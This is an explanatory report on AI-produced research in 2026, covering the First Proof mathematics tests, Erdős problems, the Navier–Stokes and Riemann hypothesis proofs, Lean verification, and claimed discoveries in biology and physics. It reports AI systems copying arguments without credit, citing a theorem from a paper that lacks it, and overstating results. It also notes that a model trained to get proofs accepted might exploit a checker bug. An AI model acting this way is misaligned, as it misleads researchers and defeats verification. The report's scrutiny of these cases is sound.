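Before any of these results came out, Martin Hairer, one of the February organisers, said he had not seen a plausible example of a language model "coming up with a genuinely new idea and/or concept", according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). The June proofs contain new arguments and a new special case, but it is more doubtful that they contain a new concept.

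Other answers misused earlier papers. On a problem about Möbius bands (strips joined into a loop with a half-twist), three systems adapted the argument of a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Two of them did not cite it, and ProofCouncil's answer followed parts of it line by line, including the labels. The organisers said they would have flagged a human author for plagiarism. On Guth's problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to one of his earlier papers, which does not contain that theorem.

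Citation had improved by October, but the referees still found it adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. Checking such work is slow, and in June Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived of the project, counted "how hard it is to check these solutions" among the main findings, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

### Where the experiments disagree

The experiments split the work between people and AI in different ways. The table shows who did each part before the outside judges saw the result.

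| Experiment | Choosing the question | Finding a method | Carrying it out | Judging the result | Explaining it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Ideation–Execution Gap* | AI or experts, on set topics | AI or experts | People | People | People |
| AI Scientist-v2 | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Hart's mini-paper | Hart | Mostly Hart | AI | AI, then Hart | AI |
| Kirgis's two questions | The papers' authors | AI | AI | AI | AI |
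| First Proof, June and October | Mathematicians | AI | AI | AI | AI |

The least evidence is about how well AI systems choose research questions. Only Si's studies and the AI Scientist involved this step, and both used models that are now old. The First Proof organisers regard posing good questions and inventing useful definitions as at least as important as proving things, and wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for testing either.

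Results differ most on what AI could do in 2026 once somebody had supplied the question. ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems in October, while the agents in Kirgis's experiment made no substantial progress on either of their two problems. Newer models may explain some of the difference, since ProofCouncil had GPT-6 Astra by October and Kirgis's team used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model than GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved five problems in June.

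The passing standards also differed. In June, First Proof's referees had to rate any correct and comprehensible proof "minor revisions" or better, however bad its writing or citations were. The NeurIPS authors also marked the agents' papers for clarity, significance and originality. Some of the proofs that passed would have failed under similar criteria, and the referees said that a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's unattributed Möbius proof immediately. The agents' papers, however, would have failed even with better writing, because their conclusions did not follow from their evidence.

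The form of the task probably matters most. Guth asked for a proof of one exact statement, so a system that finds a gap in its argument has a specific problem left to fix. The agents given a NeurIPS question had to decide what would count as an answer, which data would be convincing and when to give up on an approach. An AI reviewer could point out that their paper was weak and list its many faults, but the list didn't show them what to do instead. Kirgis and colleagues note that AI has already beaten human experts on tasks where a program can score every attempt, such as training a small language model faster.

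Even in mathematics, the systems varied in how well they judged their own answers. In October, Siege declined to submit answers to five problems and got three of the other five right, while Humanize got none right. The ability to recognise a bad answer does not seem to develop automatically with the ability to write a plausible proof.

In October, GPT-6 Astra scored seven out of ten on problems that had been solved but not published. That is below its near-perfect score on FrontierMath's hardest tier and above its 3% on the open problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*. This fits the idea that solved but unpublished problems are a middle case, but the three sets also differ in subject and difficulty, so the scores do not isolate the effect of having a known answer.

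## New mathematical results produced by AI

If an AI correctly solves a problem thought to be open, the result is new unless someone had already solved it. Mathematics is the best place to look for such results because a proof doesn't require a laboratory, and other people or a computer can check it.

### Erdős problems with forgotten solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which of them are solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved the problems, and Weil deleted his post. The search was useful, because an old paper may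 contain a solution without mentioning Erdős, but the model had produced no new mathematics.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent that drafts a proof, checks it for errors and revises it, later worked through about 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. Human experts were able to grade 200 of its answers and found 137 of them fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were correct only under a reading of the problem that Erdős could not have meant. The remaining 13 answers were useful, which is 6.5% of the 200 but less than 2% of the 700. Solutions to eight of these problems were already in print, so about five of the answers appeared to be new.

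Google DeepMind's researchers thought these problems had stayed open mainly because few people had tried them. They also warned that a model can reproduce a proof from its training data without identifying it as someone else's work.

The company's researchers proposed a two-part label for AI results in mathematics. One part rates autonomy, from mainly human work through collaboration to essentially autonomous work. The other rates significance on five levels, from negligible novelty to a landmark breakthrough, with publishable research in the middle. A headline such as "AI solves open problem" leaves out both. Aletheia's new Erdős solutions rate high on autonomy but low on significance.

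### Harder problems in the first half of 2026

Epoch AI tried to avoid problems with forgotten solutions by asking mathematicians for ones that they or their colleagues had seriously tried to solve. Its collection, FrontierMath Open Problems, contains questions whose answers a program can check, for example by testing whether a construction has the required property. In March 2026 Epoch AI confirmed that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved one of them, about networks whose links can join more than two points. Astra's 3% on *FrontierMath Erdős* corresponds to two more solutions.

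A more important result followed in May 2026. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs. Pushing the square into a diamond made of two equilateral triangles gives five. With many points, a suitable grid gives somewhat more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below n<sup>1+δ</sup> once n is large enough.

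An OpenAI model answered an 80-year-old question by finding a counterexample, which consists of ever larger arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed δ. A week later, human researchers built on the counterexample to obtain a further result.

That summer OpenAI claimed that its model Astra had made ten mathematical advances, according to Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme*. One improved a limit, unchanged since 1978, on how densely spheres can be packed. OpenAI said running the model cost $2,000, not counting its training or the researchers' work.

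### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Millennium Prize problem that Altman mentioned in Abu Dhabi concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers and weather forecasters use to predict how fluids move. The main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each point, p is the pressure, ν is a measure of internal friction and f is any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side is the sum of the forces on it. The difficulty comes from the term (u·∇)u, which can concentrate energy into smaller and faster swirls, while the friction term νΔu spreads it out again.

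Jean Leray showed in 1934 that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* explains that nobody could prove whether the swirls would overpower the friction after that. If they do, the velocity at some point in the fluid becomes infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a *blowup*. Real water cannot do this, so a blowup would mean that the equations had stopped describing it.

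The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. For the problem about these equations, it accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Two of them, A and B, are that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, and the other two, C and D, are that a fluid under a smooth outside force can break down.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, along with a version in Lean. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the company claimed to have proved both statements C and D of the official problem description. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex then spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it spins faster.

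OpenAI's staff chose the problems that their unreleased model worked on. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, they assigned it all six that were still open, including Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the researcher Noam Brown: "We didn't expect it to solve any."

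Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that 100 agents started on the Euler equations, a simpler case with no internal friction. They found blowups after about 50 hours, which suggested that Navier–Stokes could be solved too. The effort grew to about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours in all. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. OpenAI said a similar project would have cost a customer $15 million.

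### The dispute over human work

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blowups in fluids under forces that were not smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, extended this work to smooth forces. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that Buckmaster and Alpöge worked for almost a year with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex and had their breakthrough on 15 August. They published blowups for the Euler equations and two related problems hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster apologised for the state of the papers, saying outside pressure had forced him to release them early.

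He also released a statement saying that OpenAI had started work on the problem only after hearing about his progress, and asking whether it had trained its model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex. He said OpenAI's staff told him that the model did not look up user data, but that they did not answer when he asked again about training. He stressed that he was not accusing anyone of using the drafts.

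OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But The Pioneer reported that the company could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. OpenAI acknowledged that the pair's result on the Euler equations came first.

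The quarrel was also about authorship. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, Buckmaster said that Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, had offered to let him write the paper on the full Navier–Stokes result if Alpöge, who works for a competitor, was not a co-author. Bubeck called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory". Understanding AI argued that OpenAI had broken mathematicians' norms in any case, because a researcher who hears of a colleague's promising early results is not supposed to race to finish the work first. If everyone did this, mathematicians would have to keep ideas secret until publication.

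No public evidence shows whether the drafts influenced the model. If they did, the Navier–Stokes result would still be new, since nobody had published a proof before, but the AI would deserve less of the credit. Either way, people had identified a route before the agents started. One reader of Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) argued that finding the route was the hard part, since many agents can explore a route once somebody knows which one to explore.

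OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. The Next Web took this as a sign that the company doubted whether a blowup under an outside force would meet the Clay Institute's criteria. That is a guess about OpenAI's motives, and statements C and D of the official problem explicitly allow a smooth force. The proof leaves open whether blowup can also occur without an outside force.

In November, AFP reported that mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but had not fully vetted it, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. In early December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* relayed a BBC report that people had still not verified it with the same confidence as the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

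### The 722 papers and what Lean can check

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, drawn from about 4,000 problems. About 40–45% of the papers came with Lean code. Three papers without Lean code were later retracted because of a sign error. The retractions probably explain why Mehta gives the total as 719 in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*.

Lean can check that the proof in a piece of code establishes the theorem stated there, but a person still has to check that the statement means what the paper claims. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean for mathematics, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is 3 or more. The post's version covers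 all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

Lean would reject any proof of this false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a correct proof of a theorem that nobody intended.

The blogger at Xena counted about 38 papers for which OpenAI's Lean code never states the main theorem. One contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result from the paper, which the blogger still found impressive. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. The blogger had no reason to think the other Lean proofs would fail, but nobody had yet run the necessary tests on many of them.

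Checking a statement can itself be a large job. It is easiest when all the concepts are already in Mathlib, a Lean library that people have built and checked. Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. When the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem about symmetry, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The blogger at Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

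Lean can have faults too, including in its *kernel*, the part of the program that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic. In August 2026 Lean's chief developer published an account of a kernel bug that could have let a false proof through. An AI trained to get proofs accepted might find and use such a bug, so checkers also run important proofs through other kernels, written separately in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that two kernels are unlikely to share a bug.

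Until recently, people had formalized few proofs because they had to write the code by hand. Hales says the Lean-style proof of the Kepler conjecture, a statement about stacking spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines of code. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. A standard formula estimates about 78,628, which is 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the formula's error for primes up to x cannot grow much faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million.

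Riemann connected the error to the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …

He extended the function to complex numbers, which have two parts and correspond to points on a flat map. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that all its other zeros lie on one vertical line, where the first part of the number is ½. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, mathematicians had used computers to confirm this for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many.

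On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, Buckmaster's collaborator on the fluid problems, posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code on his website. He wrote that he believed he had discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude". *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the note dates the work from 6 October to 16 November. The note also claims a proof of the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

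The starting point was a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement about simpler number systems. To count the solutions of an equation, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution, as (x − 3)<sup>5</sup> is zero five times over at x = 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repetitions. If each solution counts M times, the equation has at most d/M solutions. This limit is strong enough to prove the result.

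"Zero many times over" has no obvious meaning for ordinary whole numbers, so the method needed a substitute. Alpöge's note describes a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. The more primes the argument involves, the longer the chain must be.

Accounts of the note differ on who thought of the chain. Maier writes that Alpöge credits the idea to Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he found the chain and Claude worked out how long it had to be. Both accounts say Claude supplied crucial steps. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mint, 2026) and that he had not yet mastered large parts of the mathematics. He warned in a footnote that his description of Claude's parts, drawn from a machine-written summary, "might make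 zero sense".

The human contribution was still considerable. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge steered the research towards a promising approach. The proof would probably count as a collaboration of landmark significance on Google DeepMind's scale.

### How people checked the Riemann proof

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) used four tests to certify that the statement and the proof were correct.

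| Test | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| Is the Lean statement really the Riemann hypothesis? | Used the version already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement and not another? | Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement |
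| Is the proof valid? | Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof |

Two of the independent checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is consistent. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect the result.

Some longer checks, including a full run of the official comparison tool, were still running on the morning of 22 November, but none had rejected the proof, according to Maier. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who documented the checks, told Scientific American that the chance of anything suspicious was "approximately zero". The statement was in Mathlib long before anyone had a proof, unlike the definitions behind Axiom's theorem. This matters because Anthropic had a commercial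 interest in the result, having made its stock-market debut the day before the announcement.

The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its rules require that a proof be published in a qualifying outlet, that at least two years pass after publication, and that mathematicians generally accept the proof. By December no journal had published a full human-readable account, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that the institute would consider an award only once formal verification was complete.

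A separate team also claimed on 20 November to have used AI to solve a three-dimensional Navier–Stokes problem. Nobody outside that team had checked its proof when Hindustan Times reported the two claims.

### Whether people could have found these proofs

The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, and the question about Navier–Stokes for about 90. Many of the best mathematicians had wanted to solve them, so these proofs are much closer to being beyond human reach than Aletheia's answers to neglected Erdős problems. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the Riemann hypothesis, told AFP, "I don't think any human was about to find this."

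But he also expected there to be simpler ways to prove it. If he is right, a person might eventually have found one. Less work has also gone into old problems than their age suggests. International Business Times reports that many experts spent little time directly on the Riemann hypothesis because they saw no clear way to solve it.

The case that AI did something beyond human reach is weaker for Navier–Stokes. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found a promising approach, and Buckmaster and Alpöge were making progress with it, though they also used AI. Several readers of Computational Complexity thought people had been getting close. It is easier to show that the agents were fast than that they were necessary, since they took 88 hours to do what might have taken a few people months or years.

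People might have been able to prove the Riemann hypothesis but not to write this particular proof. At the rate of the Kepler project, 17 million lines would take 680 years of human work, which a few hundred mathematicians could share. The comparison is rough because AI-written code is often longer than it needs to be. An AI-written proof from the company Math Inc. about packing spheres in 24 dimensions shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning.

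As with Strominger's gluon problem, nobody has shown that people could not have solved any of these without AI.

### Objections from mathematicians

A group of mathematicians who won the Fields Medal has published a statement about AI and mathematics. A reader of the blog Computational Complexity cited it to explain why some people think OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes without advancing the science. Another reader asked whether Grigori Perelman, the first person to solve a Millennium problem, had advanced science or "just" solved a problem. The reply was that other mathematicians had found further uses for his techniques.

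By that standard, the unit distance counterexample advanced mathematics, because people built on it within a week. It is too early to judge the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs by the same standard, since few people can yet use their methods.

Nobody, including Alpöge, can explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end. In his note, Alpöge put the length of a prose version at more than 250,000 pages, but International Business Times later reported that he had apologised for a joke about the figure. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" about the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

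In an Associated Press story that HeadTopics carried as *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Rutgers University mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that reading a proof should leave a mathematician with a deep understanding of why the result is true. He trusted the computer to be "way pickier" than he was, but he still had to do the work of understanding the proof himself.

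A proof that nobody understands can still be useful. Many published theorems begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption. Checkers have already combined Alpöge's code with older Lean code to prove Robin's inequality, an upper bound on the sum of a number's divisors. Mathematicians already knew that this inequality was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so they could use the new result without following its proof. Alpöge expects that he and others can simplify the argument considerably, and he plans to write it up properly.

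One objection is that the result is not really mathematics. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng compared the Riemann proof to a helicopter flying to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but "nothing to do with mountaineering", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Her point is about the purpose of doing mathematics, and one can accept it while agreeing that AI proved the hypothesis. Nestor Guillen, a mathematician at New York University, thought that people would keep solving problems, as they keep dancing and making music.

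Hannah Fry was more worried about money, asking in New Scientist how universities can justify funding a mathematics department if AI can extend knowledge faster and more cheaply than people. One answer in The Week's survey of opinion was that mathematicians have always done more than produce proofs, and that people who can understand a result and connect it to other ideas will become more valuable.

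*People posed every problem in this record*, and in the largest cases they also chose which ones to try. The First Proof organisers pointed out that, besides solving problems, mathematicians invent definitions and work out which questions are worth asking. If the substitute for Stepanov's method was Claude's idea, it may be the best candidate so far for a new concept from an AI, but other mathematicians need to understand it before they can say how new it is.

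Building theory also requires care that can be missing even when a proof is correct. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, accept that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems". But they oppose calls to translate all of mathematics into code as quickly as possible, because they think a badly planned effort would probably do lasting damage.

*Credit for earlier work can disappear.* Mathematicians from Cambridge, Oxford and other universities signed the Leiden declaration on the risks AI poses to mathematics. Clubic reports that the declaration criticises AI developers for not always acknowledging the human work behind their models' proofs. First Proof's referees made the same complaint about citations. Lean cannot detect missing credit, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the idea.

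These objections also show that the label "PhD-level" fits the Riemann proof poorly. No doctoral student has ever submitted a more important result. But the examiners Mullins and Kiley interviewed expected candidates to be able to explain their arguments, and when the proof was announced, neither Alpöge nor anyone else could explain this one.

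## Claimed discoveries outside mathematics and how novelty is checked

Lean let people confirm the Riemann proof within days, but other fields have no equivalent. Biologists have to test a claim about an enzyme in a laboratory, which can take months, and a theory of gravity has to match observations as well as be internally consistent. Earlier work is also harder to find, because it may be in a laboratory's unpublished data or a footnote in an old dissertation. An AI discovery in biology may matter more to most people than a proof about prime numbers, but it is usually harder to check for correctness and novelty.

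### An enzyme system found in viruses

Anthropic formed a biology research group in the spring of 2026 and announced its first discovery on 23 September. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company wrote that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a string of short, repeating DNA sequences beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. One gene codes for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and the other for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria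 that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named its find ART, for "array-associated reverse transcriptases".

People gave the agents their first instructions and did all the laboratory work. Anthropic said that in between, the agents decided which leads to pursue. If so, the agents helped choose the question, whereas people chose the question in most of the experiments and mathematical results.

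Anthropic's claim of novelty was fairly narrow. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, but Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the second protein as parts of a larger system. First experiments suggested that ART might be programmable, like CRISPR, but nobody knew what it does in nature. Anthropic published the results as a preprint, a paper that other scientists have not yet reviewed. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released.

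Within days, a University of Copenhagen biologist named Mestre said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched its work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He said the team had studied ART and related molecules for four years and regularly used Anthropic's models for three, according to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*. He asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or had partly drawn on his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no *published* study describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists could not see records of that input.

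Both accounts could be true, because Mestre's Copenhagen team had not published its findings. Outsiders cannot compare them with Claude's until it does. If the team had already found the same system, Claude's result was new to the scientific literature but not to humanity. The result would still be good evidence of Claude's ability, provided the model had not learned from the team's data. Buckmaster raised a similar question about the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into OpenAI's software before the Navier–Stokes proof.

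### A theory of quantum gravity

Physicists have tried for decades to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics, which describes matter and energy at very small scales. The usual method starts with a fixed spacetime and treats gravity as small ripples in it, but precise calculations then give infinite answers.

On 25 November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a preprint that proposes a way round this. He gave Stanford University as his affiliation and also works for OpenAI, which supplied the computing. He said he had worked intensively with GPT-6 Astra for months and used about 400 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

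Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, starts from two events, one later than the other. Light spreading from the first event and light converging on the second form two cones, which enclose a region called a *causal diamond*. He describes gravity inside the diamond using data on the cones and solves the equations that restrict these data. He then converts the remaining data into quantum quantities and joins neighbouring diamonds by matching their shared boundaries.

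As a test, he calculates what happens when a pair of gravitons, the quantum particles of gravity, appears and disappears. His answer is finite, although the usual approximation gives an infinite one. A simpler calculation shows how that can happen. Take the area under the curve

1 / ((1 + x)(1 + gx))

for all positive x, where g plays the part of the strength of gravity. If g is 0.01, the area is about 4.65. Someone who begins by treating g as zero, and plans to add small corrections later, gets the area under 1/(1 + x), which is infinite.

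Chandrasekaran also claims to recover the known formula for a black hole's entropy (a quarter of its surface area in suitable units) and, in the appropriate limit, Einstein's equations.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, thought the part of the argument that uses only Einstein's theory looked sound. But the paper "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity", wrote Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* He had several specific objections:

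- Physicists can solve the restrictions in more than one way before they make the theory quantum, and the choice will almost certainly change the resulting theory.
- The entropy calculation does not count the black hole's microscopic states. It depends on a proof that a region has finitely many independent states, and Oppenheim thinks that proof assumes its own conclusion.
- The argument for recovering Einstein's equations uses a mathematical object that Chandrasekaran never constructs.
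- Results should not depend on how physicists label the points of spacetime. Chandrasekaran takes this as an axiom, and Oppenheim says he never shows that any theory satisfies his axioms.

On the last point, Chandrasekaran writes in his introduction that an appendix does show this for the form of general relativity he uses. Other physicists have to work through 83 pages to settle the disagreement.

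Few had done so when the first reactions appeared. Oppenheim had Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and check the paper against each. They listed 21 and judged that the paper solved one minor obstacle, sidestepped seven, used assumptions to get past six and did not mention the other seven. He knew the field well enough to trust the overall verdict but had not checked every detail. The physics blogger at atdotde skimmed the paper, discussed it with Claude and concluded in *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026) that important issues remained.

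Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, called the paper "worthless slop" in a discussion below his blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (Woit, 2026). He did not point to a particular error but said he had seen thousands of similar claims about quantum gravity, and they had not worked out. That record is a good reason to expect the theory to fail, but it is little help in judging the AI's contribution, because most of those claims came from people.

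According to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*, the astrophysicist Hontas Farmer thought the findings overlapped with many published ideas and offered nothing testable. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was impressed by the amount of work, which he thought would have taken years before AI.

Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that Oppenheim defends a rival theory, and that Chandrasekaran himself calls one step heuristic, meaning reasonable but unproven, in a footnote. Critics have not shown that Chandrasekaran's theory is wrong, but he has not yet persuaded them that it works, so the preprint is poor evidence that AI can help make a major discovery in physics.

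Publication in a journal would not necessarily confirm a claimed discovery. In December 2025 the physicist Steve Hsu announced that *Physics Letters B* had published an article based on an original idea from GPT-5. According to *Theoretical Physics Slop* (Woit, 2025), Oppenheim examined the article and concluded that AI was now "contributing incorrect ideas to published physics papers".

In physics, Lean can show that a theorem about some equations is true, but not that the equations describe the particles physicists have observed. For example, OpenAI described one of its AI-written manuscripts as proving the existence of "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the established theory of particles. Woit objected that the construction had nothing to do with the Standard Model, because it contained no Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass.

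Physicists can check a more limited claim quickly. Strominger chose a gluon problem that experts could state clearly, and he and his colleagues took a week to work through the AI's solution and check the calculations by hand, according to the Harvard Gazette. Their check is much better evidence of a new result than the gravity preprint, although the gluon result is far less ambitious.

### The author of an 1808 sketchbook

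Yale's Beinecke Library has an unsigned sketchbook from 1808 with scenes from a journey between Montreal and Fort William. Many people travelled this route, so the scenes alone did not identify the artist. The historian Mark Humphries asked GPT-6.2 Astra who drew them, and it named the French aristocrat Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot as the most likely artist. The model also found a travel journal by Rohan-Chabot, which a doctoral dissertation had cited in 2014. Humphries compared the handwriting and the descriptions of the journey and found that they matched, according to IO+. Claude Fable 5.2 named the same man but did not find the journal.

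Humphries's check is stronger evidence than the agreement between the two models, because the models may have been trained on many of the same texts. The attribution appears to be new, but at least one person had already read the journal, and anyone who compared it with the sketchbook might have made the connection.

### Three questions about a claimed discovery

These cases raise three separate questions. People need to answer the first two before they call a result new. The answer to the third determines how much they can learn about the AI from the result.

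1. *Is it right?* A false theory of gravity is not new knowledge, even if nobody has thought of it before.
2. *Was it already known?* A search of published work can show that a result is old but cannot prove that it is new.
3. *Whose idea was it?* A correct and new result may owe little to the AI if a person supplied the main idea.

| Case | Is it right? | Was it already known? | Whose idea was it? |
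|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme system | The function is unknown and the paper unreviewed | A Copenhagen group says it had unpublished work on it | The agents', says Anthropic; Mestre asks whether his data helped |
| Quantum gravity | Critics doubt it | At least one critic sees overlap with published ideas | Unclear how Chandrasekaran and Astra divided the work |
| Gluon problem | Physicists checked it by hand | The experts knew of no solution | Physicists posed the problem; AI found and proved the answer |
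| Sketchbook | The handwriting matches | The journal was known, but apparently not the link | Humphries chose the question; AI suggested the name |

The answer to the third question often depends on what the researchers choose to disclose. At an OpenAI event in October, Chandrasekaran used an earlier project on black holes to explain how he divides research work with AI agents. He chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while the agents develop calculations, try other approaches and review arguments, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026). If he worked the same way on the gravity preprint, Astra did much of the technical work, while he made most of the decisions about what to study and which results mattered.

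Nathaniel Craig, a particle physicist visiting OpenAI for a year, gave a fuller account of another paper. Physicists often calculate with a grid of points in place of continuous space. This works well for electromagnetism and the strong force, but for about fifty years they have had trouble applying it to the weak force, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Martin Lüscher worked out one approach for a simpler case in 1998. Craig proposed a strategy for extending that approach, then revised the strategy over several rounds with Astra and outside experts before arriving at an "Astra-led proof". *AI and Chiral Fermions* (Woit, 2026) notes that Craig had apparently never written a paper on this subject before, and that Astra acted as a mathematician collaborator.

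Even an honest account cannot always separate the researcher's contributions from the model's. RAND predicted in June 2025 that researchers would pass ideas back and forth with language models so often that it would be hard to tell how much credit a model deserved. Craig's several rounds of revision are an example. If a model rejects a physicist's first plan and the physicist thinks of a better one in response, both have contributed to the idea.

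### How well AI systems judge novelty

Researchers also ask language models whether somebody has already studied their topic. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), Guy Zyskind of the University of Miami tested how reliable the answers are. He took 40 research questions from papers accepted at a 2026 conference on language models. The papers had appeared after the tested models were trained, and peer reviewers had accepted them as new. Zyskind let each model search for papers from before the submission deadline but hid the paper that answered the question.

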